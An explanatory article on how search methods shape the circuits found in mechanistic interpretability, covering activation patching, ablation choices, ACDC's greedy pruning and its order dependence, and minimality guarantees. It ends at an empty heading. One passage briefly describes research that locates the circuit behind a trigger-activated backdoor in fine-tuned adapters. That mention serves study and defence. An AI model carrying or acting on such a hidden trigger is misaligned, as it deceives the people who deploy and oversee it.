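# How search methods shape which mechanisms interpretability researchers find

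## What circuits are and why they have to be searched for

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines the computation inside a neural network to try to explain how the network produces its behaviour. The network learns this computation from data and nobody writes it down, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Often they look for a circuit, a small subset of the network's parts and connections that is responsible for one behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. Even a small language model has too many subsets to test them all, so researchers depend on search methods. Two methods, or two runs of the same method, can return different circuits for the same behaviour.

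### The network as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. The list begins as an encoding of the token and its position. Components read from the stream and add their output back into it. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) process the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

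Components only add to the stream, so its contents at any depth are the sum of the starting encoding and the outputs of all earlier components. A head in layer 9 can therefore read the output of a head in layer 2 directly. This lets researchers draw the model as a computation graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output reaches another's input.

Researchers usually search for circuits in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) also counts the token input and the output logits as nodes, which brings its graph to 158 nodes. Each head has three separate inputs. The query and key determine where the head looks, and the value determines what it copies. Counting every connection from an earlier node to a later input gives 32,491 edges,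 which papers round to 32,000.

Researchers choose the graph's level of detail. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a researcher could equally draw single neurons, or a separate node for every token position, which would make the graph larger.

A circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out, so 32,000 edges have 2^32,000 possible subsets, a number with 9,633 digits. Conmy and colleagues report a 68-edge circuit for one behaviour of GPT-2 small, continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Even if they had known the circuit's size in advance, there would have been about 10^210 ways to choose 68 edges out of 32,000.

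### One patch, step by step

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of over 100,000 such sentences. Working backwards from the output by hand, the team arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Later researchers have often used that circuit as the reference answer for automated searches.

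Nearly all of this work builds on a basic experiment called activation patching, which replaces an internal value from one run of the model with the value from a run on a contrasting input. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook for the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens, gives measured results for a pair of IOI prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to", and the right answer is "John". In the corrupted prompt, John gives the bag, so the right answer is "Mary".

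1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher stores the output of every component. John's logit comes out 3.202 above Mary's. This gap is the logit difference.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the other prompt. Mary is now ahead, and John's logit minus Mary's is −3.337.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with the value stored from the clean run. Everything downstream of that head then runs as normal.

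To compare heads, researchers put the result on a scale from 0 (no better than the corrupted run) to 1 (as good as the clean run):

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the patched run gave a logit difference of 0. The recovery would be 3.337 / 6.539, or 0.51, meaning that patching that one head restored about half of the lost logit difference. In the actual demonstration, which averages over eight prompts, the heads that mattered included three in layers 7 and 8, which presumably pass information about the repeated name to the end of the sentence. Three more, in layers 3, 5 and 6, presumably detect the repetition.

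Patching can only reveal components that behave differently on the two prompts. Both prompts need a name at the end, so the parts of the model that detect this do the same thing in both runs, and patching them changes nothing.

The example put clean values into a corrupted run, which is called denoising. In noising, the researcher puts corrupted values into a clean run and checks whether the behaviour is damaged. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two methods are not symmetric. Suppose a component C works only when both A and B supply the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks C, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone does not restore C, because B is still corrupted. If either signal is enough for C,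 denoising finds both A and B, but noising them one at a time misses them.

### Switching parts off

Testing a whole circuit means switching off everything else, which is called ablation. The crudest version, zero ablation, sets a component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output having its usual average size. Mean ablation substitutes that average, which removes whatever varies between prompts and keeps what is constant. It can still produce a value that never occurs in practice. For example, if a component's outputs lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another real input, as in noising. This keeps each value realistic but requires suitable pairs of prompts.

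The choice of ablation can change which parts look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched each head of GPT-2 small on the IOI task after corrupting the prompt, either by swapping the repeated name or by adding random noise to it. They scored each head by the probability of the right answer and flagged those with unusually large effects. Swapping the name flagged three of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, but neither of the two that detect the repetition. Adding noise flagged two heads from the first group and one from the second. They tested every head directly, so the difference came from the type of corruption and not from a flawed search. A fair comparison of search methods therefore has to use the same form of ablation for each method.

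### Scoring a circuit and comparing two

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone, with the rest ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. One common version, which Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, set out, holds all edges outside the circuit at their corrupted values and takes a ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit on clean input − corrupted baseline) / (full model on clean input − corrupted baseline)

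With the IOI numbers above, a circuit that reached a logit difference of 2.55 on the clean prompt would score (2.55 + 3.337) / 6.539, or 0.90. The best score is 1, and a higher score means that the circuit overshoots the full model. This can happen when a circuit omits the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct answer's logit.

Logit difference also uses only two tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to every possible next token. If the full model gives token t the probability P(t) and the circuit gives it Q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the probabilities match and positive otherwise, so it penalises overshooting as well as falling short. It is also affected by changes unrelated to the task. Khadka turns it into a score by dividing it by the divergence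 with every edge cut and subtracting the result from 1. A score of 1 again means a perfect match, and 0 means the circuit is only as close to the full model as the empty circuit is.

None of these scores improves just because a circuit is smaller, and the full model is perfectly faithful to itself, so every search has to trade faithfulness against size. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest circuit that works.

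Researchers usually compare two circuits by their overlap, also known as the Jaccard index or IoU, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one circuit has 100 edges, another has 80, and they share 60, then there are 120 distinct edges in total and the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5.

The index gives lower scores than one might expect. Two ten-edge circuits with eight edges in common score 8/12, about 0.67. It also conflates disagreement with difference in size, since a 50-edge circuit contained in a 100-edge one scores only 0.5. However, two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small would share about 0.3 of an edge on average, so even a score of 0.2 is far above chance. High overlap also doesn't guarantee similar performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that two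 circuits can share many components without both being faithful.

### Four ways to search

*Greedy pruning* starts with the whole graph and removes parts one at a time, making each removal permanent if it does little harm. The best-known version is ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues.

*Gradient scoring* estimates the effect of every patch at once, instead of testing edges one by one, and keeps the edges with the largest estimates. The estimates come from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each internal value. Nanda reports in *Attribution Patching* that this takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, whereas ordinary patching needs a forward pass for every patch.

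*Learned masks* attach an adjustable switch to each edge. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, sets all the switches together to preserve the behaviour while leaving few edges on.

*Exhaustive enumeration* tests every subset of edges. A network with 20 edges has about a million subsets, which a computer can manage, but each additional edge doubles the number. Only enumeration can guarantee a complete list of answers, and it is feasible only for very small networks.

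### Why two searches may disagree

One possibility is that a search has made a mistake or got stuck. A greedy method can reach a local minimum, a circuit that none of its permitted moves can improve even though a better one exists. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) describes a likely case in a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. The researchers compared their own method, PATCHES, with a greedy procedure that swept back and forth through the layers, removing whatever seemed unnecessary. The greedy circuits were larger overall, and two of them failed on fresh test data, while none of the PATCHES circuits did. The paper attributes this to early removals that the greedy procedure could not undo. If a second search finds a smaller circuit that is at least as faithful on the same prompts and under the same test, that suggests the first search failed in this way. So does a change in the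 quality of the result when only the order of the tests or the starting point changes.

Noise in the data is a separate problem. A search uses a finite sample of prompts, and an edge that matters a lot on one prompt may matter little on the next. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, and found that an edge's effect typically varied by about half its average size. They also repeated a gradient-based search on 100 redrawn sets of prompts. Across three models and three tasks, the mean overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means that they share about 72% of their edges. Researchers can test for noise by repeating the same search on redrawn prompts. If the circuits change, and change less as the sample grows, the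 sample was too small.

Noise and search error interact. Wu and colleagues replaced the scoring formula in a gradient-based search and got circuits that were as stable or more stable when the prompts were redrawn, so part of the earlier instability came from the formula. They also found variation that a larger sample would not remove. When GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups depending on the sentence's wording, and the groups shared almost no edges. The model most likely handles the two wordings differently, in which case the searches were finding different mechanisms.

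Finally, more than one circuit may be correct. Suppose two routes through a network carry the same information and either one is enough. A circuit with either route then passes every test. This is called non-uniqueness, and neither more data nor a better search will remove it. To show it, researchers need two different circuits that score equally well on the same large set of fresh prompts. The circuits should also be similar in size, and neither should contain an edge that could be removed without lowering its score. Otherwise the finding is trivial, because adding a harmless edge to any faithful circuit produces another one.

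Unstable results alone do not establish that more than one circuit is valid. Méloux and colleagues note that their shifting circuits are what one would expect if several valid circuits existed, but that a small sample or a crude approximation could produce the same pattern.

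## Greedy pruning of GPT-2 small and the order in which edges are tested

Conmy and colleagues built ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, to automate the patching experiments that researchers had been running by hand. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the graph's level of detail. ACDC then prunes the graph, testing each edge once. The result of a test can depend on which edges ACDC has already removed, so the order of the tests can change the final circuit.

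### The rule, step by step

A run requires a computation graph, a set of clean prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ (tau) that limits how much damage removing one edge may do.

1. The circuit starts as the full graph.
2. ACDC sorts the nodes from output to input and works through them one at a time, starting with the output.
3. At each node, it takes the incoming edges in turn. It cuts one edge temporarily, so that the edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt, and runs the model. Every edge it cut earlier also carries its corrupted value.
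4. It measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced circuit, averaged over the prompts. It removes the edge permanently if

   KL(full model, circuit without the edge) − KL(full model, current circuit) < τ

5. Otherwise it restores the edge and moves on to the next one. Whatever remains at the end is the circuit.

ACDC works backwards from the output. Once it has cut every edge leaving a head, nothing the head computes can reach the output. Cutting the edges that enter the head then does not change the divergence at all, so ACDC removes them all too. One decision near the output can therefore remove a whole branch of the network.

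ACDC never returns to an edge, so removals are permanent. This limits the search to one test per edge, or about 32,000 tests for GPT-2 small, but each test measures an edge's importance only in the circuit as it stood at that moment. An edge may be useless while thousands of others are in place and become important after some of them are removed, and ACDC has no step for restoring it.

The rule also limits how much each removal can add to the divergence, but not the total. The full graph has zero divergence from itself, so the final divergence is the sum of the changes from all the removals, and it can approach τ multiplied by the number of edges removed. In one IOI run with τ = 0.00398, Conmy and colleagues kept 443 of 32,923 edges. (Their total is 432 higher than the count given earlier, or three extra edges per head, presumably because they include the links from each head's query, key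 and value to the head itself.) In principle, the 32,480 removals could have added up to a divergence of 129. The real total is bound to be far lower, since most removals change almost nothing and some bring the circuit closer to the model. But about 110 removals that each add just under τ would reach 0.44, the divergence that Conmy and colleagues measured for the hand-found IOI circuit.

Small errors do add up in practice. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with thresholds between 0.00025 and 0.0016. The circuits they used to choose those thresholds had divergences between 0.24 and 0.50, at least 150 times the threshold. Their paper states the rule differently, requiring the total divergence after a cut to stay below the threshold. That version would have prevented this accumulation, so their software probably applied the original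 step-by-step rule.

### The original validation

Conmy and colleagues validated ACDC in 2023 by checking whether it could recover circuits that people had already found by hand. Their best-known result is a 68-edge circuit for the greater-than task, in which the model completes a span of years. All 68 edges belonged to the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types.

The hand-found circuit has 262 edges in the same graph, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of them. The run used a measure specific to the task, the difference in probability between valid and invalid years, instead of the KL divergence. When the team varied the threshold and scored how well ACDC separated the circuit's edges from the rest, it scored 0.461 with this measure and 0.853 with the KL divergence, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team drew the curves behind these scores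 pessimistically, which lowers both numbers. The 68-edge circuit came from one good setting, and ACDC did much worse at others.

On the IOI task, a run with a high threshold and a coarser graph took eight minutes on one GPU and kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the hand-found circuit. The run at τ = 0.00398 also found heads that lower the correct answer's logit, which the high-threshold run had missed, but it included several heads outside the hand-found circuit. Conmy and colleagues caution that the hand-found circuits are unreliable, since they probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

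These tests measured agreement with earlier work, not whether ACDC would return the same circuit if it tested the edges in a different order. The team did find one case where the order mattered. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their numbers are arbitrary, but ACDC has to take them in some order, and Conmy and colleagues normally went from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. They also tested ACDC on the induction task, where a model is given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" and has to continue with "ley" by copying from earlier in the text. Using a small transformer with two layers and 305 edges, they found that going from lower to higher numbers was important for getting good results. They did not report how large the difference was, but if renumbering the heads can make the circuit better or worse, at least one of the orders led ACDC to an inferior circuit.

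### Two heads, either of which is enough

For example, suppose a model chooses between two names, and heads A and B both send the right name to the output. Either head is nearly enough on its own, and A is slightly better than B.

| Heads still connected | Probability of the right name | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0 |
| A only | 0.94 | 0.0009 |
| B only | 0.93 | 0.0034 |
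| Neither | 0.50 | 0.4946 |

Let the threshold τ be 0.00398 again. If ACDC tests A first, cutting it raises the divergence by 0.0034, which is below the threshold, so ACDC removes A. Cutting B would then raise the divergence by another 0.4912, so B stays, and the researcher reports B as the mechanism. If ACDC tests B first, cutting it raises the divergence by only 0.0009, so ACDC removes B and keeps A. ACDC always keeps the head it tests last, even when that head is the weaker one, because it never compares the two heads with each other.

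The effect spreads to earlier layers. Suppose ten edges feed only head A and ten others feed only head B. When ACDC cuts either head, it also removes that head's ten incoming edges. The two testing orders then produce circuits of eleven edges each with no edges in common, even though the only choice was which of the two heads to cut.

The threshold determines whether the order matters. With τ at 0.002, ACDC would keep A even while B was still there to take over, but it would cut B, so both orders would end with A. With τ below 0.0009, it would keep both heads. A lower threshold therefore removes some order effects but produces a larger circuit. It cannot help if the heads are perfect substitutes, because cutting the first one then has no measured effect.

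Conmy and colleagues tested the case of perfect substitutes in an appendix. They built a transformer with one layer and two heads, whose MLP works as an OR gate: its output is 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. The formula is

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where x and y are the outputs of the heads and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Both heads output 1, so the gate gives 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. With one head set to zero it gives 1 − ReLU(0), which is still 1. With both set to zero it gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. ACDC removed the first head it tested and kept the other. The right answer in this test was to include both, since both feed the gate.

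Noising the two heads one at a time finds neither, but ACDC finds one of them because it tests the second head after removing the first. However, the finished circuit doesn't show that the removed head was a substitute. A researcher who saw only that circuit might conclude that the model depends on the remaining head and expect disabling it to stop the behaviour, although disabling it in the full model would change nothing.

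Order can also matter because of how the researcher scores the circuit. In an early version of ACDC, Conmy and colleagues tried to match the full model's logit difference on the IOI task. During a single run, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, so it could be above or below the target. Suppose the target is 3.5 and an edge contributes 0.5. If ACDC tests the edge when the circuit is at 5.0, it removes the edge because doing so brings the circuit closer to the target. If the circuit is at 3.0, removing the same edge makes the match worse, so ACDC may keep it. The team found that this made runs inconsistent and more dependent on order, which was one of their reasons for preferring KL divergence.

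### Shuffling the heads in GPT-2 small

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order matters in a real language model. They ran ACDC on GPT-2 small with the IOI task and changed only the order in which it processed the heads within each layer. ACDC still worked from the last layer to the first, with the threshold fixed at 0.00398. The order was the only source of randomness, so noise in the data cannot explain the differences between the circuits.

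They did this with zero ablation and with interchange ablation, which is another name for resample ablation.

| | Interchange ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 353.4 | 2,194.7 |
| Edges in every circuit | 174 | 302 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 608 | 6,951 |
| Average accuracy | 90.75% | 87.50% |

With interchange ablation, 174 edges appeared in every circuit, about half of the average circuit's 353 edges. By chance, two random sets of 353 edges would share only about four. The other half of each circuit varied with the order in which edges were tested. In total, 434 edges appeared in some circuits but not others, and the averages imply that a typical one of these appeared in about 41% of the runs.

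With zero ablation, the stable part was only 14% of an average circuit, and the circuits together covered more than a fifth of all the edges in the model. Chen and colleagues did not test why. One plausible reason is that a circuit under zero ablation needs many extra edges to keep the model's internal values in their usual range, and many different sets of edges might do this equally well.

Chen and colleagues do not report how many orders they tried. (The 20 runs mentioned in the paper belong to a separate experiment with learned masks.) The number matters because each new run can only shrink the set of edges common to all circuits and enlarge the set found in at least one. It would take at least three circuits of the reported average size to cover 608 edges while sharing 174, and the zero-ablation figures require at least four. The ratio of 174 to 608, 0.29, also depends on the number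 of runs, and it understates the overlap between two typical circuits. Two circuits of average size that share at least 174 edges have an overlap of at least 0.33, and the true average could be much higher.

It is also unclear whether the circuits were equally good. Chen and colleagues write that changing the order "does not significantly harm the quality of the circuits", but they give only the average accuracy for each kind of ablation. Accuracy here means the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and the full model scores 100% because the team kept only prompts the model gets right. An average of 90.75% could mean that every circuit scored about 91%, or that some scored 99% and others 80%.

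This limits what we can conclude about the model from the experiment. Chen and colleagues count it as evidence against the idea that each task has a single, or nearly single, mechanism. It would support that conclusion if the circuits performed equally well and contained no unnecessary edges, because testing edges in different orders would then have found different valid routes, as in the example with heads A and B. But different orders could also leave behind different unnecessary edges, or use up the tolerated error in different places. The experiment clearly shows that order affects which circuit is found, but not how much of the variation comes from the existence of several valid circuits and how much from a poor search.

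There is some evidence that ACDC searched poorly under zero ablation. Learned masks in the same paper produced circuits that averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy, while ACDC's circuits had more than twice as many edges and were 12 percentage points less accurate. The comparison favours the masks, because the team trained them on the choice between the two names, while ACDC tries to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Even so, the gap is large enough that ACDC's circuits look like poor solutions.

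The experiment also did not show what the 174 stable edges do. Chen and colleagues do not list them or report how well those edges alone perform the task.

### What repeated runs can fix, and what they cost

The easiest response is to fix the order, so that everyone who runs ACDC on the same prompts gets the same circuit. This makes the result reproducible, but it hides the order effect without removing it. Researchers have not agreed on a standard order. Chen and colleagues describe testing lower-numbered heads before higher-numbered ones as the default, which is the reverse of what Conmy and colleagues describe for most of their experiments.

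A more informative approach is to repeat the search with several random orders and record how often each edge appears. Compute rises in proportion to the number of runs, so twenty orders on GPT-2 small would take about 650,000 edge tests, each over the whole set of prompts. These runs would still cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, since there are about 10^104 ways to order the twelve heads within each of the twelve layers.

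The amount of computation ACDC needs depends on the model. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) described ACDC as too slow for more than a few hundred examples or for models with billions of parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues have since used it on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, with about a thousand examples per circuit. Extracting 75 circuits, including the search for suitable thresholds, took them about 736 GPU-hours. They note that this computing time limited how many repetitions they could run.

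The researcher then has to combine the runs, and each way of doing so has a weakness. Keeping only the edges that appear in every circuit gives a small set that does not depend on the orders tried, but the set may not work as a circuit. In the example with heads A and B, each head is missing from some runs, so this rule would discard both, and the remaining circuit would perform no better than chance. Keeping every edge that appears in any circuit would include both heads, but also every unnecessary edge that any run failed to remove. For the GPT-2 small experiment, this would give 608 edges with interchange ablation (72% more than the average circuit) and 6,951 with zero ablation.

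Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges found in most runs as a compromise. They developed this rule for circuits from different samples of prompts, where the edges common to most conditions accounted for nearly all of the circuits' effect in the larger models. It should also filter out edges that survive only under an unusual order. But it handles substitutes badly. If two heads are interchangeable, each will appear in about half of the random orders, and which one is kept will depend on chance. If three are interchangeable, each will appear in about a third, and the rule will usually drop them all. Any combined circuit therefore needs its own faithfulness test, because the original circuits' scores do not apply to it. The frequencies can also help researchers identify substitutes. Two edges that each appear in about half of the runs, but never in the same run, are probably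 substitutes, and a researcher can check by cutting both at once.

Choosing a better order takes much less computation than trying many. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) compares two removal orders in a different setting, the search for circuits inside adapters, which are small add-ons that researchers train to change a model's behaviour. The behaviour in this case was a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular trigger sets off. The search removed units of the adapter one at a time, either at random or in order of attribution, an estimate of how much each unit contributes.

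For the study's sparse adapters, the random order made every circuit larger, but all the circuits still passed the final check. The sets of units that survived under different orders overlapped by only 7–23%, with a shared core of three to nine units. The order mattered less for dense adapters. The typical number of surviving units rose from 165 to 211, but the final circuit, which includes some units restored in a later step, stayed the same size in 12 of 15 runs.

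ACDC could use the same idea by testing the edges into each node in order of estimated importance, starting with the least important. Gradient scoring could supply the estimates using negligible compute compared with 32,000 separate tests. In the example with heads A and B, accurate scores would put B first, and ACDC would keep the slightly better head. But the order would depend on the accuracy of the scores. When Conmy and colleagues tried a gradient-based method on their OR gate, it found neither head, so its scores could not have been used to decide which one ACDC should test first.

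## How close greedy search comes to the smallest circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which no pruning order leads to a good circuit, so choosing a better order can't help. They also work out when greedy pruning leaves nothing unnecessary in the circuit, and they compare the sizes of greedy circuits with a lower limit on the size of any circuit that works. Their experiments use small vision networks because a program can check a circuit in such a network against every input in a region instead of a sample.

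### Six nodes that no order can prune

The example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It uses XOR, which gives 1 when two values differ and 0 when they match, so any value XORed with itself gives 0.

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | x2 |
| 2 | x1 |
| 3 | x1 |
| 4 | x1 XOR x2 |
| 5 | x1 XOR x2 |
| 6 | 0 |

The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Nodes 2 and 3 cancel, nodes 4 and 5 cancel, and node 6 adds nothing, so the output always equals x2. A circuit counts as faithful only if it gives x2 for all four possible inputs.

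Greedy pruning can remove only node 6. Removing node 1 makes the output 0. Nodes 2 and 3 cancel each other, so removing either one makes the output x1 XOR x2. Removing node 4 or node 5 makes the output x1. These outputs are the same whether or not node 6 has been removed, so the search stops at five nodes in any order, although node 1 alone would be enough.

The five nodes are a local minimum. Of the 64 subsets of the six nodes, 16 are faithful and 14 of those have fewer than five nodes, but a greedy search cannot reach any of the 14 without passing through an unfaithful subset. Repeating the search in random orders would return the same five nodes every time, and a researcher could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that the circuit is right.

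A search that could also remove two nodes at once would drop nodes 2 and 3, then nodes 4 and 5, and leave only node 1. But GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, and in other networks three or more parts might cancel together.

Hadad and colleagues give a second example that uses ordinary network operations: ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x. Removing either ReLU term changes the output for positive x, but removing both changes nothing. A milder version of the same problem could arise in GPT-2 small, where the heads that lower the correct answer's logit partly offset those that raise it.

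### Four kinds of minimality

The word "minimal" can mean at least four things. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Kind | Meaning | Example from the six nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Nodes 1 to 5 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | Nodes 2 and 4 |
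| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | Node 1 |

Nodes 2 and 4 together give x1 XOR x1 XOR x2, which is x2. Neither node works alone, so neither can be removed, but the pair is twice as large as the smallest circuit.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) introduced quasi-minimality as a goal that a search could reach quickly. A binary search is enough. It lists the parts in some order and removes the first half. If the circuit still works, it tries removing more of the list, and otherwise it tries removing less. It stops when it finds a number k such that the circuit works without the first k parts but fails if the next part is removed too. For GPT-2 small's edges this would take about 15 tests, but the circuit could still contain thousands of unnecessary edges.

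Hadad and colleagues prove that repeating a greedy pass until no more parts can be removed always yields a locally minimal circuit, though the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of parts. ACDC makes only one pass, so it can keep an edge that later removals make unnecessary.

Definitions that researchers have used for real circuits have a similar gap. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* reports that a circuit can meet the formal criteria Wang and colleagues applied to their IOI circuit (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) while containing a smaller circuit that also meets all three.

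### When one pass is enough

Greedy search fails on the six-node network because adding a part can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Node 1 is faithful alone, but nodes 1 and 2 together are not. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if a circuit that passes it still passes after any parts are added.

If a test is monotonic, meaning that no subset of a failing circuit can pass it, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. The search keeps a part only if the current circuit fails without it, and later removals only shrink the circuit. Any smaller subset of the final circuit lacks at least one kept part, so it is a subset of a circuit that already failed and must fail too.

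The guarantee does not make the result unique or as small as possible. Suppose a behaviour needs either part P alone or parts Q and R together. If the search tests P first, it removes P because Q and R are still there, and then has to keep both of them. If it tests P second or last, it ends with P alone. Both circuits are subset-minimal, but four of the six orders find the one-part circuit and two find the two-part circuit.

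The proof also relies on a fixed pass-or-fail test of the whole circuit. ACDC limits only the extra damage from each removal, so the guarantee does not directly apply to it.

Common tests are not generally monotonic. With zero ablation, restoring one of two parts that cancel each other out can break a circuit that worked without either. Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test is monotonic under certain conditions. This test requires the circuit to match the model on every input in a region, whatever values the removed parts take from a second region that contains the first. Restoring a part then gives it a value the test already covered, so the circuit still passes.

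For this to hold, values from different inputs must be free to mix. If one neuron takes some value on one image and another neuron takes some value on a second, a single image in the region must produce both values. Layered networks will rarely satisfy this exactly, because earlier neurons determine the values of later ones. The experiments used nested regions, as the proof requires, but Hadad and colleagues do not report checking that values could mix freely.

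### A lower limit from blocking sets

Even a subset-minimal circuit may be much larger than the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues estimate the difference without testing every subset by looking for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal from the full network breaks the behaviour.

In the example with P, Q and R, removing P and Q leaves only R, and removing P and R leaves only Q. Neither is enough on its own, so the blocking sets are {P, Q}, {P, R} and {P, Q, R}. Every working circuit must include at least one part from each blocking set. A circuit with no part from a blocking set would fit inside what remains after removing that set. That remainder fails the test, and under a monotonic test nothing inside a failing circuit can work.

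A hitting set includes at least one member of every blocking set. The smallest one here is {P}, which is also the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that the two are always the same when the test is monotonic and the list of blocking sets is complete. An incomplete list still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. If the search had found only {P, Q}, it might pick Q alone, which fails the test, but the result would still correctly show that any circuit needs at least one part.

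Without monotonicity, the limit can be wrong. In the XOR example, removing any one of nodes 1 to 5 breaks the output, so each would count as a blocking set of its own. This would imply that a circuit needs all five and that the greedy result is the smallest possible, when one node is enough.

The team tested the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The network has 34 neurons in layers of 13, 11 and 10, though the paper gives the total as 31 in places. For each of 50 images, they searched for a separate circuit and looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons. This required checking at most 6,579 groups of neurons per image, compared with about 17 billion possible circuits.

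No greedy circuit was smaller than its lower limit, and in some runs the two were equal in size. If the test was monotonic, greedy search found a smallest circuit in those runs. Hadad and colleagues do not say how many such runs there were or how large the gap was in the others. A greedy circuit smaller than the limit would have shown that the test was not monotonic. But the XOR example shows that a greedy circuit can match the limit even when the test is not monotonic and the limit is wrong.

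The test was also lenient because the replacement values came from images almost identical to the original, with each pixel changed by at most 0.012, so switching a neuron off often changed its value very little. In one run, a circuit with no neurons passed, and the team excluded it. The circuits in this experiment therefore identify the neurons through which small changes could move the output, but they may leave out some of what the network uses to recognise the digit.

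### Checking a region instead of a sample

The larger experiments compared two versions of the same greedy search. Both set removed parts to zero and worked from the last layer to the first. One version tested each removal on three images of the same class. The other checked each removal over every image that differs from one of those three by at most a small amount per pixel. It used a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. The team joined the full network to a copy of the candidate circuit so that both received the same image, and the verifier checked whether their outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance.

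The experiments used MNIST and three other image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and TaxiNet contains runway views that a network uses to predict a steering value for an aircraft on the ground. The circuits' parts were neurons for MNIST and filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image) for the other datasets. "Robust" in the table means that the verifier confirmed the circuit for the whole region.

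| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts in the network | 34 | 72 | 48 | 8 |
| Average size, sampled search | 12.6 | 16.5 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Average size, certified search | 15.8 | 19.2 | 29.6 | 6.8 |
| Sampled circuits that were robust | 19.2% | 46.5% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| Certified circuits that were robust | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time, sampled search | 0.31 s | 0.23 s | 0.11 s | 0.01 s |
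| Time, certified search | 612 s | 2,971 s | 991 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits are guaranteed to score 100% because the search accepted only removals that the verifier had approved. The more informative results are that most of the sampled circuits failed, and that between 2% and 26% more parts were enough to avoid this. A circuit fails if the difference exceeds the tolerance for any image in the region, so a failing circuit may still match the model on nearly every other image, and may even pick the right class on the image where it fails.

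The failure rate also depends heavily on the size of the region. On MNIST, 46% of sampled circuits were robust when each pixel could change by 0.005, but none were robust at 0.05. The certified circuits at 0.05 averaged 28.8 of the 34 neurons, so they hardly narrowed down the network.

The results also depend on the output measure. When the team required only that the correct class keep half of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits were robust, and they averaged just 5.2 neurons.

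### A better search or a stricter test

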